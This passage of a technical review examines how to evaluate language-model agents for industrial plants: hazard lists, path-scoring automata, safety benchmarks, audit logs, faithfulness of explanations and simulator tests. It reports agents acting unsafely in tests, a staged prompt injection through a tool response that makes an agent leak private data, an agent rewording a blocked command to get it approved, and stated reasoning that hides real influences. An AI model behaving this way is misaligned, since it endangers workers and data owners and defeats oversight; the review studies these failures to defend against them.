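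An agent could do well on most of these measures by shutting everything down, unless the evaluation counts unnecessary stops. If faults are rare, even a fairly accurate agent can stop more healthy pumps than damaged ones. Suppose 30 of 3,000 demands concern a damaged pump, and the agent stops 95% of the damaged pumps and 2% of the healthy ones. It will stop about 28 damaged pumps and 59 healthy ones. Operators who see about two unnecessary stops for every correct one may start to override the agent, even when it is right.

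### Who writes the list of forbidden actions

The harmful-action rate counts only actions that someone has listed as dangerous, so an agent can repeatedly take a dangerous action that is missing from the list and still get a perfect score. Engineers normally draw up these lists through hazard analysis, and some now use language models to help.

One method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is based on the observation that many accidents in complex systems occur while every component works as designed. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the commands that each controller can give. They then consider whether each command would be unsafe if the controller omitted it, gave it when it should not, gave it at the wrong time, or applied it for too long or too short a time. For example, stopping the damaged pump before the standby is running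 is a command given at the wrong time. Engineers derive a constraint from each unsafe command and can turn it into an entry on the list.

The results of leaving hazard analysis to language models are discouraging. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers go through a plant section by section and consider deviations such as "no flow" or "high pressure". *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19–37% of the scenarios written by models were semantically valid, and that the suggested safeguards relied heavily on procedures for people to follow. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) compared ChatGPT and Gemini on STPA and a related method. It found weaknesses in both models, although ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive and followed the instructions more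 closely.

Guerin and colleagues quote a much lower error rate. They give hallucination rates of 8–23% in process-safety review, citing Dokas's *From hallucinations to hazards* (2026), a benchmark of language models for hazard analysis. The two results need not conflict, since a scenario can contain no invented facts and still make no sense for the plant. Guerin and colleagues do not name the models or explain what counted as a hallucination, so an engineer can't apply the range to a particular tool.

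Better software around the model may prevent some of these errors. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, list typical faults of such tools, including references to standards that don't exist and constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their tool creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. The tool also blocks distribution of the finished report until automatic checks find no errors, unless an engineer overrides the block and gives a written reason.

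In a test with 20 adversarial cases, the tool's 21 rules for the model raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no effect. But a language model still writes the original list of controllers and commands. If the model leaves out the command that starts the standby pump, the tool creates no entries for that command and its completeness check doesn't detect the omission, so an engineer who knows the plant has to check the original list.

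### Scoring the path as well as the result

Once the list exists, software can check an agent's actions against it. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) does this with a deterministic finite automaton, which consists of a set of states Q, a set of actions A, a transition rule α that determines which state each action leads to from the current one, a starting state q₀ and a set of acceptable final states F. A simple automaton for switching from a damaged pump to its standby has four states.

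| State | Permitted change | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged pump running, standby off | Start the standby | Both running |
| Both running | Stop the damaged pump | Standby running alone |
| Standby running alone | Open a work order | Finished |
| Finished | None | – |

The agent may read a sensor in any state without changing anything. An action counts as harmful if the current state has no rule for it, so stopping the damaged pump is harmful in the first state but permitted in the second. The software records a harmful call and leaves the automaton in the same state, so the agent can still finish the task.

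Suppose the agent reads the vibration data and then tries to start pump 3, which a mechanic has locked out for repair. An interlock blocks the command. The agent then starts the standby pump, stops the damaged pump and opens the work order. The plant ends up in the right state, so the agent would get full marks on a test that checks only the final state.

CORE compares the agent's path with the correct one. It first removes steps that change nothing, such as the sensor reading, which leaves the agent's path with four steps, one more than the correct path. It then calculates five scores.

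| Score | Calculation | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Path correctness | 1 − 2L ÷ (m + n + L), where L is the number of edits needed to turn one path into the other, and m and n are their lengths | 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 |
| Path correctness with order | Average of path correctness and a score for how well the shared steps keep their order | (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.88 |
| Prefix criticality | 1 − weighted share of harmful steps, where each step counts half as much as the one before | 1 − 1/1.875 = 0.47 |
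| Harmful-call rate | Harmful steps ÷ all remaining steps | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Efficiency | Length of the correct path ÷ all calls, including readings | 3/5 = 0.60 |

Users can halve the weight at each step or choose another rate. Michelakis and colleagues give early mistakes more weight because they can spoil later steps. This is reasonable for a wrong diagnosis that leads to a wrong repair, but it doesn't fit the locked-out pump. If the agent had tried to start pump 3 at the end, its prefix criticality would have been 0.93, although the mechanic would have been in the same danger. CORE also counts every harmful call equally, and in one of its examples the harmful calls are just two unnecessary copies of a message, so a plant would have to add severity levels.

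The rule that a harmful call leaves the state unchanged also holds only if something blocks the call. Without the interlock, pump 3 would have started, and the automaton's state would no longer have matched the plant's. An automaton for real equipment therefore needs states for what happens after a mistake, including recovery.

Michelakis and colleagues tested eight small language models in 14 simulated worlds, with about ten tasks in each. The results for five of the models show what path scores add.

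| Model | Correct final state | Path correctness | Harmful calls per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 80.5% | 0.74 | 1.25 | 4.4 |
| GPT-o4-mini | 79.8% | 0.81 | 1.39 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 68.3% | 0.46 | 4.13 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6b | 67.4% | 0.59 | 1.78 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5b | 49.3% | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.9 |

Qwen2.5-7b and Qwen3-0.6b reached the correct final state about equally often, but Qwen2.5-7b made more than twice as many harmful calls per task. It made fewer per step, roughly 0.33 compared with 0.40 for Qwen3-0.6b, because it took many more steps. The rate per task is more useful to a plant, since the number of tasks depends on the plant's needs, while the number of steps depends on the agent. Qwen2.5-0.5b made the fewest harmful calls of all eight models, but mainly because it often gave up early.

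Path scores are most useful when an agent can reach the right result by skipping a required check. In a simulated legal-compliance office, every run ended in the correct state, but path correctness averaged only 0.41, with 3.1 harmful calls per task. In the simulations with a farm robot and a robotic arm, which most resemble industrial work, only 20% and 23% of runs ended in the correct state, so checking the final state would have been enough to rule these agents out. All the models were small, and newer models may do much better.

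A plant could adapt the method to procedures already written as fixed sequences, such as switching pumps. Fault diagnosis is harder because an engineer can't list every reasonable order of investigation. *GroundEval* (2026) handles such tasks by scoring the answer separately from the evidence the agent used. For example, an agent loses marks if it answers a question about 5 March using a document from 12 March, even if the answer is right. Neither approach covers everything that matters in a plant. Michelakis and colleagues acknowledge that CORE can't represent continuous control or the exact timing within a call, so it would not detect an agent that opened the right valve too quickly.

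### How often agents behaved unsafely in tests

The best-known figures on unsafe behaviour come from office and computer work. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 356 tasks in an isolated environment with real tools, including a web browser, a file system and a messaging platform. The tasks cover eight types of risk, such as data loss, privacy breaches and financial loss. Some requests are openly malicious. In other tasks, the user means well but the easiest solution is unsafe, or a simulated colleague tries to manipulate the agent.

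The researchers measured unsafe behaviour in two ways. GPT-4.1 read each trace and judged whether the agent had done or attempted something unsafe. A program separately checked the final state for actual damage, such as a deleted file or a leaked document.

| Model | Unsafe according to GPT-4.1 | Actual damage found by the program | Never reached the risky part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 39.7% |
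| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2% | 32.9% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2% | 32.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8% | 32.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 45.0% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 43.3% |

Guerin and colleagues give this range as 51–73%, which matches the results without Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. With all seven models, it is 49–73%. Both ranges exclude tasks in which the agent never reached the risky part, often because it couldn't log in or find its way around a website. Agents behaved unsafely in about 30% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 41% (o3-mini) of all 356 tasks.

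The two measures rank the models very differently. According to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest and GPT-5 the third safest, but these two models caused actual damage most often. More capable agents may complete more of the unsafe actions they attempt. If so, a plant that upgrades its model could see fewer unsafe attempts but more damage. The damage rates of the other five models are suspiciously close together, so the difference may partly come from the checking program.

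GPT-4.1 was a lenient judge. Two experts reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's traces and found unsafe behaviour in 90% of those that had reached the risky part, while GPT-4.1 found it in 45%. GPT-4.1 often missed cases in which the agent's messages contained nothing suspicious but its tool calls carried out an unsafe request. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore regard the rates they report as lower bounds.

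None of these figures predicts how often an agent would be unsafe in a plant. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke unsafe behaviour, whereas most requests to a pump agent would offer little opportunity for it. Guerin and colleagues also point out that such general tests don't cover lock-outs, work permits or emergency shutdowns. However, several models made a private code repository public because a dismissed employee asked them to, and an agent in a plant could easily make a similar mistake by obeying a contractor whose work permit had expired. Unsafe behaviour was also common when the user meant well, at 50–86% depending on the model, so screening out malicious users would not solve the problem.

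### Thresholds for each autonomy mode

Guerin and colleagues propose a minimum score for each autonomy mode, which an agent should reach before a mine uses it in that mode. The scores give more weight to success on more critical tasks and take their measure of path correctness from CORE.

| | Suggestion | Approval | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Better than a dispatcher without the agent | 90% | Stricter, no figure given |
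| Path correctness | Better than a dispatcher without the agent | 85% | Stricter, no figure given |
| Harmful calls in safety-critical scenarios | None | None | None |
| Decisions with a complete log | All | All | All |

The percentages are provisional, and a panel of dispatchers and superintendents is meant to adjust them. The software to run the tests has not been built yet, so no agent has taken them.

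In support of the 90% and 85%, they argue that the figures are consistent with SIL 2, which allows between one dangerous failure in 1,000 demands and one in 100. But 90% success allows one failure in ten. If every failure were dangerous, the agent would fail dangerously at least ten times as often as SIL 2 permits. The comparison works only if few failures are dangerous:

0.10 × share of failures that are dangerous ≤ 0.01

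If the limit is one dangerous failure in 100 demands, an agent with a 90% success rate can meet it only if at most 10% of its failures are dangerous. In 3,000 demands, it would fail 300 times, and no more than 30 of those failures could be dangerous. Engineers usually aim for a margin below the limit. With a target of one dangerous failure in 200 demands, at most 5% of the failures could be dangerous.

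In approval mode, an engineer can catch some of the agent's dangerous failures. If the agent failed on one demand in ten and half of those failures were dangerous, she would have to catch 80% of the dangerous ones to bring their rate down to one in 100 demands. The plant would have to measure whether she can, and a SIL claim for the safety function itself would still need much more than a success rate. Weighting tasks by importance complicates the comparison further, because a weighted score of 90% no longer means that one demand in ten fails.

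The ban on harmful calls does not remove the problem, because an agent can fail dangerously without making a forbidden call, for example by overlooking a bearing that is about to seize. Guerin and colleagues derive the ban from the fail-safe principle in IEC 61508, but the standard also allows a limited rate of dangerous failures. Zero forbidden calls is still a sensible pass mark for a test, but passing does not show that the true rate is zero.

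The threshold for path correctness depends heavily on that ban. The agent that tried to start the locked-out pump scored 0.75. If it did this in 60% of its runs and followed the correct path in the rest, it would average 0.85 and meet the threshold. Guerin and colleagues justify the 85% threshold by arguing that below it, a dispatcher would have to reconstruct the agent's reasoning to confirm that an action was safe. They cite their own 2025 paper on predicting the capacity of haulage fleets, which seems unlikely to contain evidence on how people check recommendations. A plant could test the claim by giving dispatchers recommendations with known errors and recording how many they catch and how long they take.

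### Whether AI may carry a safety function

International guidance doesn't rule out AI in safety functions altogether. The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) describes risk factors and methods for three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in the design of safety functions. The report doesn't approve any particular system for these uses.

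TR 5469 describes methods, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*), is meant to contain requirements as well as guidance for the same three uses. A catalogue entry dated May 2024 lists it as a working draft. According to BSI, the British standards body, it applies to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, gives specific details on machine learning, and covers how security threats can affect safety.

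CISA and ASD's ACSC are more restrictive, advising against leaving safety decisions to language models. They published their guide in December 2025 with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* summarises its four principles as understanding the risks of AI, considering whether and where to use it, establishing governance, and building safety and security practices into the systems. The risks listed in the guide include models of the process that drift over time and ways to bypass safety procedures.

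The two positions are compatible because "AI" in TR 5469 covers much more than language models. Engineers can test a small program that recognises a person in a camera image far more thoroughly than an agent that answers open questions, because the program has one narrow task. Using an agent built on a language model is consistent with both documents only when a conventional safety function protects the equipment.

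A separate controller that blocks start commands to locked-out pumps is one such function. It would read the lock-out directly from the switch, and the agent could not change the controller's program, limits or inputs. This independence is essential because an agent that could raise a temperature limit to clear an alarm could disable the protection while trying to solve an ordinary problem. A plant should count any attempt to do so as a high-severity violation, even if the controller rejects it. The controller also needs regular tests, because a month without blocked commands could mean either that the agent sent none that needed blocking or that the controller had stopped working.

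## Measuring whether decisions can be explained and reconstructed

Suppose the pressure in the pump's cooling-water line falls from 4.0 to 3.2 bar at 14:00. The agent attributes the drop to a control valve upstream of the pressure sensor. The controller has signalled the valve to open to 60%, but it is only 40% open, so the agent concludes that the valve is sticking and asks an engineer to approve an overhaul.

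The plant can test this explanation in three ways. It can check whether someone can reconstruct the decision from records (auditability), whether the explanation reflects what produced the decision (faithfulness), and whether it helps people accept right advice and reject wrong advice (usefulness).

| Property | Measure | Check on the valve claim |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | Actions with a complete trace ÷ all actions | Find the agent's request for the valve position, with its arguments and result |
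| Faithfulness | Change in how often the agent reaches the decision when someone alters the cited cause | Replay the case with the valve at 60% |
| Usefulness | Shares of wrong advice rejected and right advice accepted, with and without the explanation | Show the case to operators, half of them without the explanation |

An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. It might leave a complete trace and accurately report that it relied on the valve position, although the real cause of the fault was a leaking pipe.

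### Whether the trace is complete

To check the valve claim against the records, an investigator needs to know which valve the agent asked about, for what period, and what the data archive returned. If an entry shows only that the agent queried the archive, the investigator can't tell whether it read the data for this valve or the one beside it.

With the full entry, an engineer can compare the claim with the plant's history. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which examines how language models diagnose faults in cloud computing, provides a checklist that also suits valve faults. Reviewers compare timestamps, look for a plausible mechanism and check whether the diagnosis names a component that only registered a problem elsewhere. If the valve began to stick at 14:06, it can't have caused a pressure drop at 14:00. Whether the mechanism is plausible depends on the valve's position, since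 closing a valve downstream of the sensor would normally raise the pressure at the sensor.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) proposes two measures of how well a log records actions. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each logged action. Suppose an agent took 200 actions and the log contains 190 of them. Of these, 150 have all five required fields, and the other 40 lack the arguments and the result. Coverage is 95% and average fidelity is 92%, but only 150 of the 200 actions, or 75%, have a complete trace. A plant should report this last figure too, because the other two overstate how complete the log is.

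The plant also needs an independent count of the 200 actions, because checking the agent's log alone won't show whether any are missing. The control system and the maintenance database keep their own records of commands and work orders, which the plant can compare with the log.

One missing log field can make a rule impossible to check. If a plant requires an engineer's approval before any valve command, but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the agent ever obeyed the rule. Nian and colleagues treat such cases as undecidable and measure the share of rules that an auditor can decide from the records. Logs that omit blocked attempts cause a similar problem. An agent might have a valve command blocked, then reword the request and get it approved. If the log contains only the approved command, the auditor sees an ordinary action and no sign of an attempt to get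 round the block.

The records must also be hard to alter. Nian and colleagues grade this from 0 to 3:

- 0: anyone with access can change entries unnoticed.
- 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- 2: a mathematical link between entries exposes any later change.
- 3: digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it.

The Eramet mining prototype keeps an append-only log, and each answer cites the calls that produced it. But Guerin and colleagues haven't published the share of actions with a complete trace.

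Concern about speed is a weak reason to keep incomplete logs. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps signed records. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible for an agent that takes 90 seconds to answer. Storing the records is a bigger burden, because a complete trace includes everything the tools return.

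### What investigators can recover without logs

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends recording at least the user, time, original request, tool, parameters, server and full response. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, also considers whether a log captures the agent's permissions. A plant would need a record of these to judge whether a valve command was allowed.

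Guerin and colleagues write that investigators often can't tell from production logs which tool an agent called, with which arguments and on which server. They cite *With or Without Logs* (Satter, Salmon and colleagues, 2026), but that study examined whether investigators could recover tool calls from a computer's working memory when logs may be missing or deleted, not what production logs contain.

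The researchers ran two coding assistants, Codex and GitHub Copilot, on one virtual machine. Each assistant received nine prompts, three for each of three tool set-ups, making 18 in total. When the assistants ran separately, the method recovered matching records for all 18 prompts. When both ran before a single snapshot of the memory, it recovered records for only 12, probably because the programs had overwritten some of the records.

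In a staged attack, a weather tool's response contained hidden instructions that led the agent to send private data back in its next call. The investigators recovered that call, including the data, but not the response that had prompted it, so they could establish what the agent did but not why. MCP messages also don't have to include a timestamp, so an investigator may have to guess their order, even for a pump switch-over, where order matters.

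Memory recovery is therefore a fallback for an investigator who arrives quickly. If a plant questions a valve repair a week later, the computer will probably have reused the memory. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Agentic AI Investigations*, studied the traces left by OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, and also found it difficult to reconstruct the context in which the agent acted.

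No one knows how often production logs are incomplete. Nian and colleagues believe that most deployed agents can't answer an auditor's basic questions. Their evidence for this is a scan of six open-source projects that found 617 security problems, such as tools that accept unchecked input. Such problems make good records less likely, but the scan didn't measure how many actions lack a complete trace.

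### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A complete trace shows that the agent read the valve position before it named the valve as the cause. To find out whether the reading affected that conclusion, someone at the plant has to change the reading and run the case again.

An agent's answers can vary even when its input stays the same, so one replay isn't enough to show what influenced an answer. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, therefore gave language models each case twice unchanged and a third time with a diagnosis from another source. Any difference between the first two answers is ordinary instability, and only a larger effect in the third counts as the influence of the added diagnosis. The cases included vibrating bearings and a simulated chemical plant. Wrong outside diagnoses overturned some correct answers in all five datasets.

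In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) run each version of a prompt 30 times. They treat a suspected cause as confirmed if changing it moves the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as refuted if the rate moves by 15 points or less.

In the valve example, suppose the agent blames the valve in 27 of 30 replays of the original data (all figures here are invented). When an engineer changes the recorded position to the commanded 60%, it does so in only 3 of 30. The rate has fallen by 80 percentage points, so the explanation was faithful. If the agent still blames the valve in 25 of 30 replays after the change, the position can't have mattered much. If the count then falls to 5 when the engineer removes an old work order that mentions the same valve sticking, the agent had repeated an old diagnosis and cited a sensor reading to support it.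 At 90 seconds per answer, each set of 30 replays takes 45 minutes.

Karvonen and colleagues found a real case of this kind in Qwen3-8B, a small model that had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model chose it every time and cited the show's popularity in its written reasoning. When the researchers moved the show to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

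The test has two problems in a plant. If the agent has two good reasons to blame the valve, removing one may not change its diagnosis even though the agent used both, so the engineer should also remove them together. Sensor readings also depend on each other. If the engineer changes the valve reading from 40% to 60% open but leaves the flow reading unchanged, the two no longer fit together, and the agent may respond to the mismatch. Changing the flow reading as well avoids this, but then the engineer can't tell which reading mattered.

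#### Evidence on written reasoning

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for the least faithful model and 89.9% for the most faithful. For answers suggested by the user, the overall rate was 53.9%. Similarly, a plant operator might write "probably the valve again" and receive a diagnosis that agrees with her without mentioning her remark.

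A model's final answer may omit influences that its internal reasoning mentions. In a keyword count on exam questions with planted hints, Young found that models acknowledged the hints in about 87.5% of their internal reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A plant should therefore keep the reasoning text if the supplier provides it. However, these percentages depend on how researchers classify the text. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Exam questions are also very different from industrial data such as pressure readings.

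Reading the reasoning carefully may not help much. When models in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reached opposite conclusions on the same question, their reasoning was still 96% as similar as in runs that gave the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. An engineer convinced by the argument about the valve might therefore also have been convinced by a nearly identical argument for a leak.

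*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which change to the input would alter their decision, and larger models more often named one that did. But one way of prompting the models made their explanations more like human reasoning and less faithful. A plant that chooses its agent's prompts by asking engineers which explanations they prefer could therefore end up with less faithful explanations.

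Karvonen and colleagues also had two models explain their own behaviour in writing, then gave the explanations to five other models. None of the five became better at predicting what a changed prompt would do. The researchers point out that another team had more success with decisions based on tables of data, which may be closer to diagnosing a pump.

Developers can build such checks into the agent. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) did so for alerts about possible money laundering. The full system scored 0.76 on a faithfulness test that removes evidence, compared with 0.57 for document retrieval alone. The gain is clear, but the score is still too low for an engineer to assume that the agent's decision depended on the cited evidence.

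### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A faithful explanation can still be useless to a busy operator. To measure usefulness, a plant would give two randomly assigned groups of operators the same advice, some of it wrong, and show the explanations to only one group. In some cases the agent would correctly diagnose a sticking valve, and in others it would mistake a leak for one. The plant would then compare how often each group rejected the wrong advice and accepted the right advice.

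Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran this kind of experiment at a Siemens electronics factory. The workers of one shift each inspected 200 product images for defects, making 9,600 assessments in total. All saw a quality score from an AI system, and one group also saw a heatmap of where the system had located a possible defect. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists each assessed 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of accuracy on normal images and accuracy on images with a defect or lung lesion.

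| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

In the factory, the heatmaps helped workers follow more correct predictions and overrule more wrong ones without slowing them down. The radiologists also followed more correct predictions, but they overruled fewer wrong ones. That drop could be chance, but it fits a common worry that explanations make people more willing to agree with the AI whether or not it is right.

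The factory result may not carry over to a control room. A heatmap shows a worker where to look, and she can compare that spot with a picture of a faultless product in about five seconds. An operator reading a paragraph about a sticking valve can make a similar check only if it comes with the valve's position and the pressure plotted on the same time axis. Even then, judging the diagnosis takes far more knowledge than spotting a missing component.

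The table also shows why a plant should compare the engineer and agent working together with each working alone. Factory workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI by itself. Kim found the same pattern when language models received a specialist program's diagnosis of the simulated chemical plant. The program alone was right in 83.3% of cases, and the combination in 77.4%. The models did not adopt the program's correct diagnosis in 140 of the 295 cases where it could have corrected them, and adopted a wrong diagnosis in 15 of the 99 cases where they had been right.

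No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of an AI agent's explanations on control-room or maintenance staff. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a similar setting, a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI panel that named the root cause of a predicted failure and suggested a procedure, while the other worked through the procedures without it. This design can show whether the panel helps, but it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

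### The claim about 85% path correctness

Guerin and colleagues set the threshold for approval mode at 85% on the assumption that, below it, redoing the agent's reasoning would cancel out the time saved. They have not tested this assumption on dispatchers.

A simple calculation shows why no single figure is likely to hold everywhere. Let c be the time it takes to review a recommendation, r the time it takes to do the diagnosis from scratch, and p the share of recommendations with sound reasoning. If the reviewer recognises unsound reasoning and redoes only those cases, her average time is c + (1 − p)r. This is less than r when

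p > c / r

If a review takes 4 minutes and a diagnosis takes 20, the agent saves time when more than 20% of its recommendations are sound. The break-even point would be 85% only if a review took 17 minutes.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer can recognise unsound reasoning. If she can't, she has to redo every case to be safe, even at 95%. She can't tell from the average which cases to redo, and nobody can calculate path correctness for a new case until someone has worked out the correct path. The Siemens workers' AI, for example, had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, yet workers who saw only its score let through 13.6% of its wrong predictions. The heatmaps reduced this to 3.1% with no change in the AI's accuracy.

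The available evidence therefore doesn't support 85% as a limit on human checking. If the claim is right, dispatchers' review times should rise sharply once path correctness falls below about 85%.

### What approval and override rates can show

Most plants with an agent in approval mode could easily report how often engineers override it. The number is hard to interpret because it combines three others:

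override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of advice that is wrong, d is the share of wrong advice that engineers reject, and f is the share of right advice that they reject. Very different values of the three can produce the same override rate. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and two engineers each override 10, giving both an approval rate of 90%. One engineer may have rejected exactly the 10 wrong recommendations, while the other may have chosen at random and caught only one of them on average.

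The override rate can fall even as workers get better at checking the AI. If the AI at Siemens were wrong on one product in 20, workers without heatmaps would override it 10.5% of the time and workers with heatmaps 6.2%. Workers with heatmaps caught more of the wrong predictions, but they would override less often overall because they rejected far fewer of the right ones.

Overrides are still worth recording, because a sudden rise after a version change is a reason to investigate the new version. Approval times also help, since an engineer who takes three seconds to approve a recommendation that takes two minutes to read has not checked it. But neither figure measures the share of errors that engineers catch, and engineers may never learn whether a recommendation they rejected was right.

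Planting errors would measure d directly. The plant mixes recommendations it knows are wrong into the normal work and counts how many the engineer rejects. If she rejects 20 out of 20, the plant can be 95% confident that she catches at least 86% of errors of that kind. The planted errors should be rare, because someone who expects mistakes will look harder for them. The pump agent's recorded failure rate was only one in 250 demands. At 500 demands a month, spreading 20 planted errors over two months would make them one decision in 50, which is still more frequent than the real ones. The software must also stop every planted recommendation before it reaches the equipment, including those the engineer approves.

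## What simulators, benchmarks and injected faults can show

Inserting wrong recommendations works as a test of engineers because the testers already know which ones are wrong. A simulator offers the same advantage for a whole plant. Researchers can make a simulated pump fail whenever they like, without endangering anyone or losing production, and they know exactly what is wrong with it. They can also repeat the fault with different agents, or several times with the same one. On working equipment, serious faults are rare, no two are quite alike, and engineers may never agree on the cause. Most tests of industrial agents therefore take place in software. In some, the agent acts on a simulated process, and in others it answers questions about recorded data.

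### Keeping a simulated plant running

The most thorough test so far of language-model agents acting on a process is probably the one in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026). The simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. It has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pumps with standbys and 11 automatic safety functions. A statistical monitor looks for abnormal readings, a diagnostic step ranks the likely faults, and a language model then proposes up to three commands. These can change a set point, reduce production, start a standby pump or request emergency cooling, but they can't bypass the safety functions.

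Vyas and Mercangöz compared five methods, mainly to learn how to check an agent's proposal before the plant carries it out. After a rejection, the agent can try again up to three times.

| Method | What it checks | If it rejects every proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No further check | Only that the plant can execute the command | – |
| Language-model judge | A second call to the same model reviews the proposal | Nothing changes |
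| Digital twin | A simulation of the next 30 minutes, compared with doing nothing | The best proposal goes ahead if it beats doing nothing |
| Fixed rules | Evidence, hazard, authority and procedures | Nothing changes |
| Fixed rules and projection | The same, plus a 30-minute simulation | Nothing changes |

Under the fixed rules, the agent has to cite evidence from a trusted record of measurements and alarms. The model's own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence.

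Each of the 20 scenarios contains one, two or three of ten faults. Without agents, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. When agents based on GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B had their proposals checked, between five and eight did. With Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, there were 13 stops without a check, seven when the fixed rules checked its proposals and 15 when it checked them itself. The increase from 13 to 15 could be chance, but this weak model's checks of its own proposals were clearly less effective than the rules.

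Five stops may be close to the best possible result. In four scenarios in which the column's condenser loses cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single command that would have kept the plant running, though the agent could combine commands, so this isn't a strict limit. They also estimate that the checked agents recovered $209,000–265,000 of a $399,000 loss. This estimate adds little to the count of stops, because about 90% of the loss is an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop.

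The comparison with 18 stops favours the agents because the simulated operator only resets interlocks, every five minutes once the faults have gone. In a real plant, an operator would respond to the alarms and might start the standby pump. The experiment therefore shows that agents can do better than no response to the faults, but not whether they can do better than a trained operator.

Vyas and Mercangöz point out several other limits. They ran each combination of model, method and scenario only once, so the results don't measure consistency, and a difference between five and eight stops could easily be due to chance. The digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, but a real twin never matches its plant exactly. They also paused the plant's clock while the agent was deciding. In the fastest scenario, the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, and the plant stops about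 seven minutes later. In a separate test, the statistical monitor took two minutes to confirm this fault. If the agent then spent 90 seconds on each of four proposals, it would act about a minute too late.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) provides two other simulated processes for such tests, a mixing unit and a stirred-tank reactor, both with faults that users can configure. For power grids, agents in *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) must find the pairs of outages that would overload a standard test network with 39 connection points. They can check only a limited number of suspected pairs in a simulator. A program hidden from the agent then recalculates the physics and scores the agent's report. The agents differed in whether they found the worst pairs, wasted simulator calls on pairs they had already checked, and backed their reports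 with evidence.

Results from different projects are hard to compare because each project describes proposed actions in its own way. *ADMITBench* (2026) offers a common format for recording and judging these actions. It demonstrates the format in two profiles but does not yet compare independent plants or vendors.

### Answering questions about real equipment

Testing an agent on recorded data takes much less work than testing it in a simulator, because nobody has to model the process. *AssetOpsBench*, by Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at IBM, uses data from cooling equipment in a data centre. It contains 2.3 million sensor readings from four chillers and two air-handling units, 53 descriptions of how parts fail, and 4,200 work orders from 11 years.

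A coordinating agent directs four specialised agents, which read the sensors, link failure modes to sensors, run forecasts and analyse work orders. In one set-up, it consults them one at a time and decides on the next step after each answer. In the other, it writes a complete plan before any of them starts.

The original benchmark has 141 scenarios, of which 42 need more than one specialised agent. One scenario is a question about how much energy a chiller will use in a particular week. The chiller was switched off in the days before, so the correct response is that the data don't allow a forecast, and an agent that gives a plausible number fails.

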